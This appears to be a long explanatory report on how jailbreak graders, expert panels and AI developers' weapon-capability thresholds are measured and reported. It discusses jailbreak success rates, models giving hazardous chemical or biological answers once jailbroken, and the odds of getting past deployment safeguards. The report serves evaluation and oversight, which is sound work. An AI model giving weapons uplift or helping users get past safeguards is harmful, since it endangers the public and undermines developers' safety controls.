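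But for another type of jailbreak, the language model was more lenient than the classifier, reporting a success rate of 37.3% where the classifier found no successes. The comparison is also flawed because the three methods chose differently among several answers to the same request. For instance, the phrase search counted a request as a success if any answer passed, while the language model used the answer it scored highest. Some of the spread in success rates therefore comes from which answers the methods used rather than how they judged them.

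Nguyen and colleagues also had three small language models rate ordinary answers from 1 to 10, before and after the answers were altered. Inserting reasoning errors lowered the average rating by 4.5 points with Qwen3 but only 1.1 points with Llama 2, although each model had a good reference answer for comparison. Rewriting answers in a fearful tone, which was meant to leave the information unchanged, lowered it by 2.0 points with Qwen3 and 0.4 with Llama 2. Qwen3 was better than Llama 2 at penalising errors, but tone also affected its ratings more.

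Bin Safi (2026) found in *The Missing Compliance Class* that small graders made the opposite mistake from the phrase search. Eight language models sorted the same 900 answers into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish, and the share they labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The smallest graders called many compliant answers evasive, apparently because the harmful content came in an innocuous-looking format.

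In a second set of 900 answers, one small grader labelled none as compliant, yet it agreed with Bin Safi's reference grader on 78.0% of the answers. The reference grader had labelled 71.6% of them as refusals, so a program that always wrote "refusal" would have agreed with it nearly as often. A developer who trusted the small grader would have concluded that a vulnerable model was safe.

The larger graders' compliance rates were closer together, with the highest about two to three times the lowest. People who labelled samples of the same answers found compliance in 27.1% of the first set and 28.2% of the second, after adjustment for how Bin Safi had drawn the samples. The reference grader's figures for the same samples were 16.5% and 14.9%. People agreed with the reference grader least on the answers it had labelled evasive, where they matched it less than half the time. They also sometimes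 disagreed with one another.

The method of grading matters even when the underlying model is the same. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders on two sets of human-labelled answers, one of 400 and one of 330. Five of the graders used the same language model, and the sixth was a specially trained classifier. The best grader, JADES, breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT came next, with 89.5% and 93.0%. The first set may have favoured JADES because its designers created that set, but a rival team created the second.

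The weaker graders included ones that ask a language model for a single overall verdict. JailbreakBench's grader, one of these, agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the second set. But a grader that always answered "failure" would have scored 78%, because people had judged that share of the answers to be failures. More than a third of the answers that JailbreakBench's grader labeled successful were failures by the human labels.

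### What a reported success rate is worth

A success rate depends on how many attempts the tester allowed, which answer counted and who or what graded it. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 requests 100 times each, with no jailbreak, and counted a request as a success if at least one of its 100 answers passed. The success rate was 100% when graded by the phrase search, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the language model. One of the researchers read the answers and informally estimated the rate at about 42%.

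The October 2026 paper on *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports the error rates of its grader, a combination of several models. The grader judged 16.4% of hazardous answers safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as hazardous. Its designers accepted more false alarms so that it would miss fewer hazardous answers. The table shows how these errors would affect results for models that give hazardous answers at different true rates, assuming the grader has the same error rates for every model.

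| True share of hazardous answers | Share the grader would flag | Flagged answers that are really hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | None |
| 10% | 42% | 20% |
| 25% | 49% | 42% |
| 50% | 61% | 69% |

A perfectly safe model would appear to give hazardous answers more than a third of the time, and a model with a true rate of 25% would look only slightly worse than one with a true rate of 10%. The benchmark's designers warn against reading its absolute rates as precise. They say the grader is stable enough to compare models with a fixed reference, which is how they award grades. The same caution applies to compliance rates in press reports, whose counting methods are usually less well documented.

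Some of these problems are easy to reveal. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many answers a grader gave each label, because hundreds of "evasive" labels and almost no "compliant" ones are a sign that somebody should read the evasive answers. These counts can't show whether the compliant answers are accurate.

### Chemists and a language model as judges

The clearest comparison of experts with an automated grader on technical instructions comes from harmless chemistry. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) built ChemCrow, which connects GPT-4 to 18 chemistry programs. ChemCrow and GPT-4 without the programs both answered 14 tasks, such as planning how to make a known drug or insect repellent. Four expert chemists and a language-model grader then judged the answers.

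The chemists generally preferred ChemCrow's answers because the chemistry was more often correct and the tasks were more fully completed. They favoured plain GPT-4 on only a few easier tasks, which it could probably answer from memory. The language-model grader preferred plain GPT-4 overall, mostly because its answers were fluent and seemed complete, with factual errors that were noticeable only on close inspection. Bran and colleagues concluded that a model that doesn't know enough to answer a question also doesn't know enough to grade the answers.

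Some of the disagreement may have come from the instructions. The chemists scored the correctness of the chemistry separately, while the language model judged whether an answer addressed the task and whether its overall reasoning was right. That standard is vaguer and makes it easier to miss a wrong fact. The models were also early. Current models know much more chemistry and biology, and the best outscore specialists on some written tests, so a lack of knowledge is a less certain explanation for a grader's mistakes than it was in 2024.

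### Where automated graders match experts

More recent studies show automated graders agreeing closely with experts in other fields. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how well AI systems investigate and repair a computer network after a break-in. Three language models from different companies graded the work against a shared rubric, and a security expert graded a sample with the same rubric without seeing the models' scores. The expert's and models' scores had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. They differed by no more than one point on 98% of the items, and the grading models were slightly stricter than the expert. The comparison used only one expert, so it can't show whether another would have agreed.

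In *PRBench* (2025), professionals wrote detailed rubrics for tasks in their own fields. Pairs of experts and three language models then marked whether each answer met each criterion. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.59 with each other. Two of the models scored 0.60 with the experts, and the third scored 0.54.

Grading against a rubric is much easier than what ChemCrow's automated grader had to do. If an expert has written that a good answer must mention a particular step, the model only has to find it. For weapons, an expert would have to write the rubric, and since a detailed rubric is itself hazardous, an outside tester is unlikely to have one. A rubric also gives no credit for what its author did not foresee, so an unusual but workable route could score badly.

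Automated graders can rank answers sensibly even in chemical and biological safety, although the grader in *FUSE* (2026) scored harmful answers about 18 points higher than three experts did. A newsroom with hundreds of answers could therefore use one to decide which an expert should read first. The newsroom should also send the expert a random sample of the low-scoring answers, because a short reply with one crucial correct detail is likely to score low.

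## Choosing expert graders and measuring their agreement

After a newsroom picks out the answers worth an expert's time, it has to choose the expert. Someone who grades one stage of the threat chain well may be little better than a careful layperson at the next. Two people with the right training may also give the same text very different scores, and a reader who sees only one score can't tell whether a second expert would have agreed.

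### Which expert for which stage

In the wedding-cake example, a pastry chef can grade the sponge, but a caterer who moves tiered cakes can better judge the fifty-mile drive. For a biological plot, a virologist can judge whether a protocol would produce the virus, and a weapons specialist can judge whether the virus would survive its release. A terrorism analyst can judge whether the plotter's purchases would attract the police.

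For the Amazon trial, Gupta and colleagues turned this division into recruitment rules. Each technical grader had to meet at least one of these criteria:

- a doctorate in the relevant field, finished or well advanced, preferably in a branch close to the agent concerned
- specific expertise in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- for the radiological and nuclear scenarios, decades of technical work at a nuclear reactor

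Operational graders needed a doctorate in the tactics of terrorists or organised criminals, substantial peer-reviewed work on the subject, or, typically, ten or more years in related military, intelligence or police roles. The researchers filled 46 technical places, with 11 or 12 for each of the four types of weapon, and 32 operational places shared across all four types. These 78 places were held by 67 people, mainly because the radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same people.

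The word "preferably" allows graders from neighbouring fields. A doctoral student finishing a thesis in a distant branch of chemistry could have graded the chemical plans. Such a student may be able to spot a missing purchase but might well miss a subtle error. Even virologists answering questions in their own areas did badly on the virology test that Zhang and colleagues used.

Both panels estimated the chance that each whole plan would work, and their answers show how much the choice of expert matters. The table gives the average estimates for plans written or revised with the model's help.

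| Scenario | Agent dispersed as intended: technical panel | Same: operational panel | Mass casualties: technical panel | Same: operational panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 11% | 23% | 11% | 19% |
| Biological | 7% | 25% | 2.6% | 19.6% |
| Radiological | 23% | 25% | 21% | 21% |
| Nuclear (smuggling) | 8%, for delivering the material | 14% | Not estimated | Not estimated |

For biological plans, the operational experts put the chance of mass casualties more than seven times as high as the technical experts did. Gupta and colleagues compared the lower of the two figures with a threshold drawn from past plots, which was 4% for biological casualties. The technical panel's 2.6% fell below it, and the operational panel's 19.6% was far above. (On dispersal, the operational panel's 25% also fell just short of the 26% threshold, so the biological plans would have missed one of the two thresholds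 whichever panel the researchers had used.)

Using the lower figure seems right here because the technical experts knew the biology, while most operational experts worked across several types of weapon. But a journalist who consulted only a former intelligence officer could have reported a one-in-five chance of mass casualties from plans that a microbiologist thought almost certain to fail.

### How the panels graded each plan

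Two technical and two operational experts read every plan independently, without knowing whether its writer had used the model. If two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on a likelihood, a third expert of the same kind graded the plan as an adjudicator. Each plan therefore received four to six gradings.

The adjudicator added a score but did not overrule anyone. Suppose one technical expert gives the production stage 2 for accuracy, another gives it 8, and the adjudicator also gives it 8. The researchers averaged all the scores, so the stage gets 6, although two of the three experts thought it nearly right. Other ways of settling disagreements also have drawbacks. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for AI safety tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that majority voting can suppress legitimate dissent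 and that leaving the decision to one person can give that person undue influence.

Scores that differed by 2 points, or by 29 percentage points, were accepted without a third reading. This is a wide margin in a study that counted a gain of 10 percentage points as material. It does less harm in a large trial because averaging reduces random errors. If each grader's score is typically off by 15 points in either direction, the average of two graders is off by about 11 points on one plan and about 1.6 points across 45 plans. A consistently harsh grader also does little damage if they grade plans from both groups, because the harshness lowers both averages.

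A journalist with one transcript gets neither benefit, so a single answer needs more graders than each plan in a trial. In practice, it usually gets one grader.

Panels like these take a lot of experts' time. The trial produced roughly 700 plans, so the 67 experts had to complete at least 2,800 gradings, or more than 40 each on average. Gupta and colleagues do not report how often they called in an adjudicator, or give any statistic for how closely the graders agreed.

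### What the agreement figures mean

The simplest statistic is the share of texts that two graders label the same way. It can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. For example, a program that always wrote "refusal" would have matched Bin Safi's reference grader on most answers.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

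kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the program above would score 0. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two people labelled the behaviour of AI agents that operate phones. In one sample, they agreed on 85.0% of the cases and had a kappa of 0.748. Those figures imply that they would have agreed on about 40% of the cases by chance.

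Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of graders and can handle numerical scores, counting close scores as partial agreement. Researchers often set a minimum alpha. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) used a minimum of 0.67, and two experts who labelled information sources by two editorial standards reached 0.83 on one and 0.69 on the other.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the usual choice for numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the graders. Suppose one grader gives three answers 3, 5 and 7, and another gives them 5, 7 and 9. An ordinary correlation would be a perfect 1, because the second grader's scores are always two points higher. The version of the ICC that measures absolute agreement would be about 0.67, because it counts that gap as disagreement.

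An ICC also depends on how varied the texts are. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated AI-written analyses of lung cancer data, and the ICC for overall quality was −0.15. A negative ICC can arise in a small sample when the graders' disagreements are larger than the differences between the texts. The experts' scores differed by an average of 0.67 points, while the gap between the two kinds of analysis was only 0.39. A reporter who sends experts only the most alarming transcripts may get a low ICC for the same reason. Adding some obviously harmless answers would raise it without improving the graders' judgment.

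Averaging several graders gives a steadier score than any one of them. If r is the ICC for a single grader, the reliability of the average of k graders is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI answers about mental health, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater was 0.269. By the Spearman-Brown formula, raising the reliability of the average rating to 0.8 would take 11 raters.

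More raters would not have settled that disagreement, because the experts held different views of what an AI system ought to do for someone in distress. Their scores differed systematically, so an average would have represented nobody's opinion. They agreed least on boundaries and ethical disclaimers (ICC 0.087). Experts who judge weapon instructions face the same problem if asked whether an answer is "disturbing" or "dangerous", but they are more likely to agree on whether a particular step is correct.

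### Three experts, 100 texts and an automated grader

In *FUSE*, a comparison of 12 commercial models, researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications measured how closely experts agree on chemical and biological material. Three experts in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 conversations and 50 single answers. In the conversations, an automated tester repeatedly pressed a model for hazardous help, and a higher score meant the model had resisted better. For the single answers, a higher score meant more harmful content. The experts did not see which model had written a text or the score the automated grader had given it.

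| Measure | 50 conversations | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| ICC among the three experts | 0.912 | 0.853 |
| Krippendorff's alpha among the experts | 0.800 | 0.817 |
| Kappa for an overall verdict (safe, borderline or unsafe) | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Average score from each expert, out of 100 | 62.9, 62.1 and 51.2 | 46.1, 43.7 and 36.3 |
| Average score from the automated grader | 82.5 | 60.4 |
| Rank correlation between the automated grader and the experts' average | 0.78 | 0.63 |

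These levels of agreement are high, especially compared with those in the mental-health study, and they suggest that a rubric can get specialists to agree closely on this kind of material.

One expert consistently gave lower scores than the other two, scored in steps of five and never gave full marks for harm. This looks more like a habit with numbers than a view about AI risk, because a low score for a conversation means the expert thought the model's defences were weak, while a low score for an answer means the expert found the content less harmful. When the researchers stretched this expert's harm scores to cover the full scale, the ICC for the answers rose from 0.853 to 0.907.

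The harm score adds up four parts: completeness, how easily someone could carry out the instructions, how easily they could get the resources, and "innovation", meaning how far the answer goes beyond what is publicly documented. The experts agreed least on innovation, the part closest to uplift. The three experts' average innovation scores were 4.4, 4.1 and 9.8 out of 25, and alpha was 0.535. By the formula above, averaging the scores of about five experts would bring reliability to 0.8. One reason for the disagreement may be that experts who judge novelty from memory depend on what they have read.

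None of the four parts measures accuracy. Three experts can agree that an answer is detailed and easy to follow and all miss the same error, so close agreement shows that a grade is repeatable but not that it is right.

The automated grader, GPT-4o-mini, ranked the texts roughly as the experts did but gave both conversations and single answers higher scores. This made the models look safer in the conversations and the content look more harmful in the answers. When most experts had called a conversation unsafe, the grader typically scored it 46 points higher than they did, compared with 3.5 points for conversations they had called safe. For single answers, the typical gap was 32 points when the experts considered the answer safe and only 2 points when they considered it unsafe.

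The researchers use the grader only to rank models. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and a stronger one might do better. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* reported preliminary signs that an automated grader could match human experts when both followed the same biology rubric.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

The STREAM standard has 28 criteria for what AI developers should publish about their chemical and biological tests. Three of the criteria concern human graders. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard with advice from 23 outside specialists in government, universities, charities and AI companies. It formally covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, rather than trials like Amazon's, but it works as a checklist for any expert panel.

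| Subject | Minimum | Full credit also needs | The Amazon trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the graders were | Qualifications and any institutional affiliation | Number of graders, how the developer recruited them, and any training | Gives qualifications, numbers and recruitment, but no employers |
| How they graded | The instructions or rubric, and whether graders worked blind | Graders per item and the method of settling disagreements | Gives all of these |
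| How far they agreed | Whether agreement was high | A suitable statistic, or a reason for its absence and a description of the disagreements | Gives neither |

For automated graders, developers should name the underlying model, describe its instructions and state whether anyone compared it with human graders. *FUSE* does all three. Its account of the calibration omits the three experts' degrees and employers and how the researchers recruited them, so it would do worse on the criterion about who the graders were.

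STREAM assesses the reporting, not the test. A developer could earn full credit for honestly describing a badly chosen panel, but readers could at least see that it was badly chosen.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard. Of its 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including eight that were fully met by one or more. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question and saying what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Individual tests met fewer criteria than the three reports combined. The best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

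These totals cover every subject in the standard, not only human grading. All three reports predate STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it, and reports on newer models may do better. Reed and his co-authors all helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their judgements. They settled their own disagreements by discussion or majority vote, then sent their findings to the companies for comment.

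### Graders with something at stake

STREAM asks for graders' affiliations because few people know enough to grade these answers, and many of those people have some interest in the result.

Google's biologists, who judged Kevin Esvelt's Gemini chats harmless, work for the company whose product they were grading. They may be excellent, and they could read material that outsiders can't. But McCaslin and colleagues give examples of companies that misled the public about safety, including tobacco companies that selectively funded sympathetic scientists and the drug maker Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases are not evidence against Google's biologists, but they explain why an unpublished verdict from inside a company persuades few people outside it.

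Outside experts may depend on a developer for fees or access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, with the filter on biological content switched off. It needed OpenAI's permission to do this and might want to be invited back. It still reported that the model had exceeded all the expert human scores on its tests of biological knowledge. David Relman also criticised the company that had hired him as a tester, but his confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming it.

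Campaigners have a different kind of stake. Esvelt has long called for tighter controls, and a frightening transcript supports his case. Someone who has argued for years that AI adds little to a search engine has just as much reputation to protect with the opposite verdict. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) cites a Nuclear Threat Initiative report that found wide variation in how biosecurity experts assess the threat from AI. A newsroom's choice of expert can therefore decide the verdict, perhaps without the newsroom noticing.

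Excluding everyone with an interest would leave hardly anyone to do the grading. A better remedy is the blind comparison described earlier, in which the same expert grades both the AI answer and a search-engine dossier. An expert's general tendency to find material about pathogens alarming or not will affect both scores, but the difference between them is still informative. This doesn't work for scientists who grade their own chats, because they will recognise the text. For a disputed transcript, the tester and the company could each nominate a grader, and both sets of scores could appear side by side. STREAM similarly asks developers to describe any notable disagreements about what their results mean.

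### Checking a text that nobody can publish

Graders can read hazardous material in confidence, but readers of the report need some evidence that the grading happened as described. STREAM lets developers leave out sensitive details if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. It recommends blacking out only the dangerous parts of example test questions. Its sample answer removes the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps but gives the number of missing steps and their approximate word count.

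*FUSE* prints a few translated exchanges without the operational details, and its researchers offer the software and blacked-out templates on request. They share the full questions, answers and conversations only with vetted applicants, citing the hazardous content and the model providers' terms, which forbid redistributing raw answers. The printed exchanges show that a model complied, how long each reply was and what kind of detail it contained, but readers can't use them to check the chemistry.

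Experts therefore have to check accuracy in private, and the public statement about their review should be specific. A statement that two virologists worked blind and gave the production stage 3 and 4 out of 10 would let readers compare those scores with the judgment of the journalist's own expert. "An independent institute has reviewed the transcript" could describe anything from a quick look to a full panel. A newsroom could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the transcript, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that experts who later see the transcript in confidence can confirm it is the same text.

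Much of the information readers need is not hazardous, including how many answers the tester collected, how the tester chose which ones to grade, the graders' qualifications and their score for each stage. Adding graders is riskier because it exposes more people to the instructions. For an answer that looks both accurate and new, a tester may have to use fewer graders than is statistically desirable.

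## What a graded answer shows about a developer's threshold determination

Suppose two virologists, grading blind, agree that a chatbot's answer is accurate and nearly complete. The developer may reply that its model is still below the capability threshold, or that the model may be above it but safeguards contain the risk. Whether the grade contradicts either reply depends partly on how the developer worded its threshold.

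### How four developers word the threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. Counterfactual assistance means help beyond what novices could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

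Anthropic calls its equivalent threshold CB-1. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model crosses it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

Amazon's threshold also covers nuclear and radiological weapons. Krishna and colleagues report that a model crosses the threshold if it provides expert-level, interactive instruction that gives material uplift over public tools and research and enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon.

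Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 because the model did not yet "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" (quoted in Stein-Perlman, 2025, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*). This is the company's reason for one finding, not its general threshold, and it mentions no user or baseline.

| Developer | Which user | Which help | Compared with | What the user must achieve |
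|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" assistance | Tools available in 2021 | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Anthropic (CB-1) | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Significant" help | No baseline named | Make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon, and deploy it |
| Amazon | A non-expert | Expert-level, interactive instruction with "material" uplift | Public tools and research | Reliably produce and deploy a weapon |
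| Google DeepMind (reason for clearing Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Not stated | Consistent or complete help | Not stated | Progress through key bottleneck stages |

None of these wordings covers an ordinary bomb or a shooting, so the GAO's bomb commander and the threat-assessment expert who read Mother Jones's conversation could both be right without contradicting any of these threshold determinations. Their verdicts are evidence against companies' claims about refusing to help with violence.

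The wordings are also vague about the size of the increase. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. At 0.01%, if 1,000 novices tried to make a known agent with the model's help, there would be about a 10% chance that any of them succeeded. No trial published so far could detect an effect that small. Amazon's researchers did set a minimum gain that would count as "material" in their own trial.

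Some companies have a second, higher threshold. OpenAI's is Critical, which a model reaches if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat without human help. Anthropic's is CB-2, which covers novel weapons and which the company revised in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold previously described help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but an answer that helped a competent team with one difficult step would count for less under the new wording.

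A reader should check which version of its policy a developer was using when it made its finding. Anthropic published four versions of its policy between February and May 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*) but was still applying the existing version on 1 September.

### Which parts a transcript can address

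Amazon's wording has the most separate conditions, so it is the easiest to check against a transcript. Experts can judge whether the instruction was expert-level, and a full conversation shows whether the model responded usefully to follow-up questions. A blind comparison with a dossier compiled using a search engine can give some evidence of uplift over public tools. But a transcript can't show that a non-expert could follow the instructions, let alone reliably produce and deploy a weapon.

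The tester is also often not the kind of user the lower thresholds cover. David Relman and Kevin Esvelt, whose chats the New York Times published, are specialists, and no company's lower threshold concerns what a specialist can do. A tester with a science degree and no laboratory training would be much closer to the person OpenAI and Anthropic have in mind.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices meet new laws. The framework gives examples for each tier of chemical and biological risk. Those for the lowest tier include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. The second tier, which has the same wording as the High threshold, covers information similar to a conversation with a specialist that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals. The information must also enable successful troubleshooting.

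A numbered protocol with exact quantities can therefore belong in the lowest tier, although reporters find that kind of answer the most alarming. The earlier one-sentence reply, which told a baker that the cake supports were too short, is closer to the second tier if the baker couldn't easily have found that answer. An expert who grades an answer against OpenAI's threshold should say whether it solved a problem that would have left a novice stuck.

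Chemical answers may be more informative about OpenAI's models than biological ones. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm, and it also uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons. An outside chemist may therefore be checking something the company has measured only indirectly.

### When the developer says the model is below the threshold

When a developer finds that a model is below the threshold, it is making a claim about what the model can do, and a reported answer is evidence about that claim. The strongest refutation would be a trial in which the people described in the threshold did much better at the relevant tasks with the model than a similar group did with only the baseline tools. An expert's grade is weaker evidence, but it may reveal something that the developer's tests missed.

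OpenAI expects outside testers to sometimes get better work out of a model than its own tests did. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, because people keep finding better ways to prompt models and connect them to tools. But it also tests versions that almost never refuse, with the best tools available at the time, so an outside tester using the public product starts at a disadvantage. If that tester still gets better work out of the model than the developer did, something was probably wrong with the developer's testing.

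The evidence needed to challenge a finding depends on how confident the developer was in it. Under an earlier policy, Anthropic tested whether a model was "sufficiently far below" its thresholds, so evidence that a model was close to one would have been enough to challenge the finding. OpenAI has treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. If a company follows this rule, an outside report only has to show that the company can't rule out the model being over the threshold, not prove that it is.

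When anyone can download a model, its developer can't monitor how people use it or take it back, so the developer's assurance has to rest mostly on the model being unable to give dangerous help. The ten answers that Stef Batalis read for NBC News came from such a model, oss-120b. Her doubt that the steps would work together was therefore reassuring, though limited, evidence about the ability that matters most for the developer's assurance.

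### When the developer already treats the model as over the threshold

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had the company's stronger AI Safety Level 3 protections, while Claude Sonnet 4 was its most capable model with only the lighter level 2 protections. An accurate, hard-to-find answer about a known pathogen would be evidence against the threshold determination if it came from Sonnet 4, but only against the safeguards if it came from Opus 4.6.

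"Safeguards" can also mean several things. OpenAI lists three claims that a developer might make about malicious users, and each would need different evidence to refute it:

- **Robustness.** Users can't get the dangerous ability out of the model, for example because it refuses and resists jailbreaks. An accurate jailbroken answer is direct evidence against this.
- **Usage monitoring.** The model may answer, but automated checks and human reviewers stop the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. A transcript counts against this only if the tester also reports how long the account stayed open and whether anyone intervened.
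- **Trust-based access.** The people who can use the model won't misuse it. The best evidence against this would be a tester who got access under a false identity, and the quality of the answer would matter less.

A developer might also claim that nobody can bypass its safeguards. One success disproves that, provided that the model gave the kind of answer the safeguards were supposed to block. Companies seldom claim this much. Anthropic, for example, says that it pays outsiders to find flaws, fixes the jailbreaks it learns about, and searches for widely available "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. These measures imply that the company thinks jailbreaks are possible, but that effective ones are hard to find and don't stay available for long.

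One success can't disprove a claim about how long it typically takes to find a bypass. Suppose a developer says that a skilled tester needs 100 hours on average, and that the chance of finding a bypass is the same in every hour. Each tester would then have only about a 0.5% chance of succeeding in the first half hour. But if 200 such testers each tried for half an hour and only the successful ones published, there would be a 63% chance of at least one report of a bypass within 30 minutes, even if the developer were right.

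Better evidence would include the number of testers who failed, how long they spent, and whether the successful method worked on other requests and still worked a week later. The tester's skill also matters, because Anthropic says its level 3 deployment standard mainly concerns people with relatively modest resources and expertise. A bypass that took a professional security team a month would therefore be compatible with the standard, unless the team then published the method.

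A model that is over the lower threshold, for known weapons, may still be below the higher one, for novel weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups make novel weapons, and called the risk low "but with substantial uncertainty". Kevin Esvelt's toxin recipe is more relevant to the higher threshold because it concerns a new kind of weapon. Even if toxicologists confirmed the recipe, it would be one step in a process that the threshold's current wording requires the model to carry from beginning to end.

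### A worked example

This example uses invented figures to show how much a report should change a reader's mind about a developer's claim that its model is below the threshold. Before reading the report, the reader thinks there is a 10% chance the model is over the threshold. The reader then estimates how likely the reported result would be if the model were over the threshold, and how likely if it were under.

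| Reported result | Chance of this result if over | Chance of this result if under | Likelihood ratio | New chance that the model is over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer looks dangerous to a reporter | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| Experts find the answer accurate and complete | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Novices with the model beat a web-only group | 70% | 10% | 7 | 44% |

In the second row, if 100 out of 1,000 models are over the threshold, 90 of them would produce an answer that experts rate highly, and so would 540 of the 900 models under it. A model that produced such an answer is one of these 630, so the chance that it is over the threshold is 90 out of 630, or 14%.

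The likelihood ratio is the first chance divided by the second. It works on odds, which in this case start at 1 to 9:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of 7 turns odds of 1 to 9 (10%) into 7 to 9 (44%). A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, however frightening the result was. The reporter's impression has a ratio close to 1 because so many answers from weaker models also look dangerous.

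The 60% in the second row can be consistent with models being below the threshold. Graders in the Amazon trial rated most of the model-assisted chemical plans expert-level but did not find any technical uplift.

A bad grade would change the reader's mind more than a good one. If a model over the threshold has a 10% chance of giving an answer that experts find inaccurate or incomplete, and a model under it has a 40% chance, such a grade would lower the reader's estimate that the model is over the threshold from 10% to under 3%. The estimate should fall less if the answer came from a jailbreak that damaged the model's performance, because a model over the threshold would then have more than a 10% chance of giving a poor answer.

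Ten accurate transcripts are less than ten times as informative as one. If a model answers accurately because the subject is in every textbook, it will probably do so all ten times whether or not it is over the threshold. Applying the ratio of 1.5 once per transcript would therefore overstate the evidence, raising the estimate from 10% to 86%. Transcripts on different stages of the threat chain, especially the stages where people usually fail, would add more than repeated answers about one stage.

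### How strong the developer's own evidence is

A reader who trusts the developer's tests might start at 2% rather than 10%, and a reader who doesn't might start at 30%. The expert grade would move the first reader to 3% and the second to 39%. The novice trial would move them to 12.5% and 75%. Much of the disagreement about an outside report therefore comes from how much readers trust the evidence the developer had already published.

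Stein-Perlman argues that this evidence mostly fails to support the companies' conclusions. His examples come from reports on models released by mid-2025. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI said the fourth was nearing the point where it could no longer distinguish between strong models. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but did not explain why o3 was still below the threshold. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human scores. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a less capable model can still be dangerous.

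Stein-Perlman also thinks companies underestimate their models by testing them badly. On one set of hacking tests, Meta's model scored 5%, and other researchers got 100% with a better setup. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman acknowledges that he picked these examples to make his point, and neither involves weapons. But the same mistakes in a biology test would make an outside tester more likely to find something the company had missed.

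Ho and Berg reviewed eight companies in June 2025 and found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They considered a low score on such tests a good sign of safety but a high score ambiguous, because the questions leave out so much of the real work. They therefore did not think the tests provided strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But they also thought the tests could not rule this out, and that Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its protections for Opus 4.

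Ho and Berg found no published information on whether four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) ran biological tests. An outside report on a model from such a company has no threshold determination to contradict. It may be the only public evidence about the model, which is a reason to take it more seriously even if the grading is limited.

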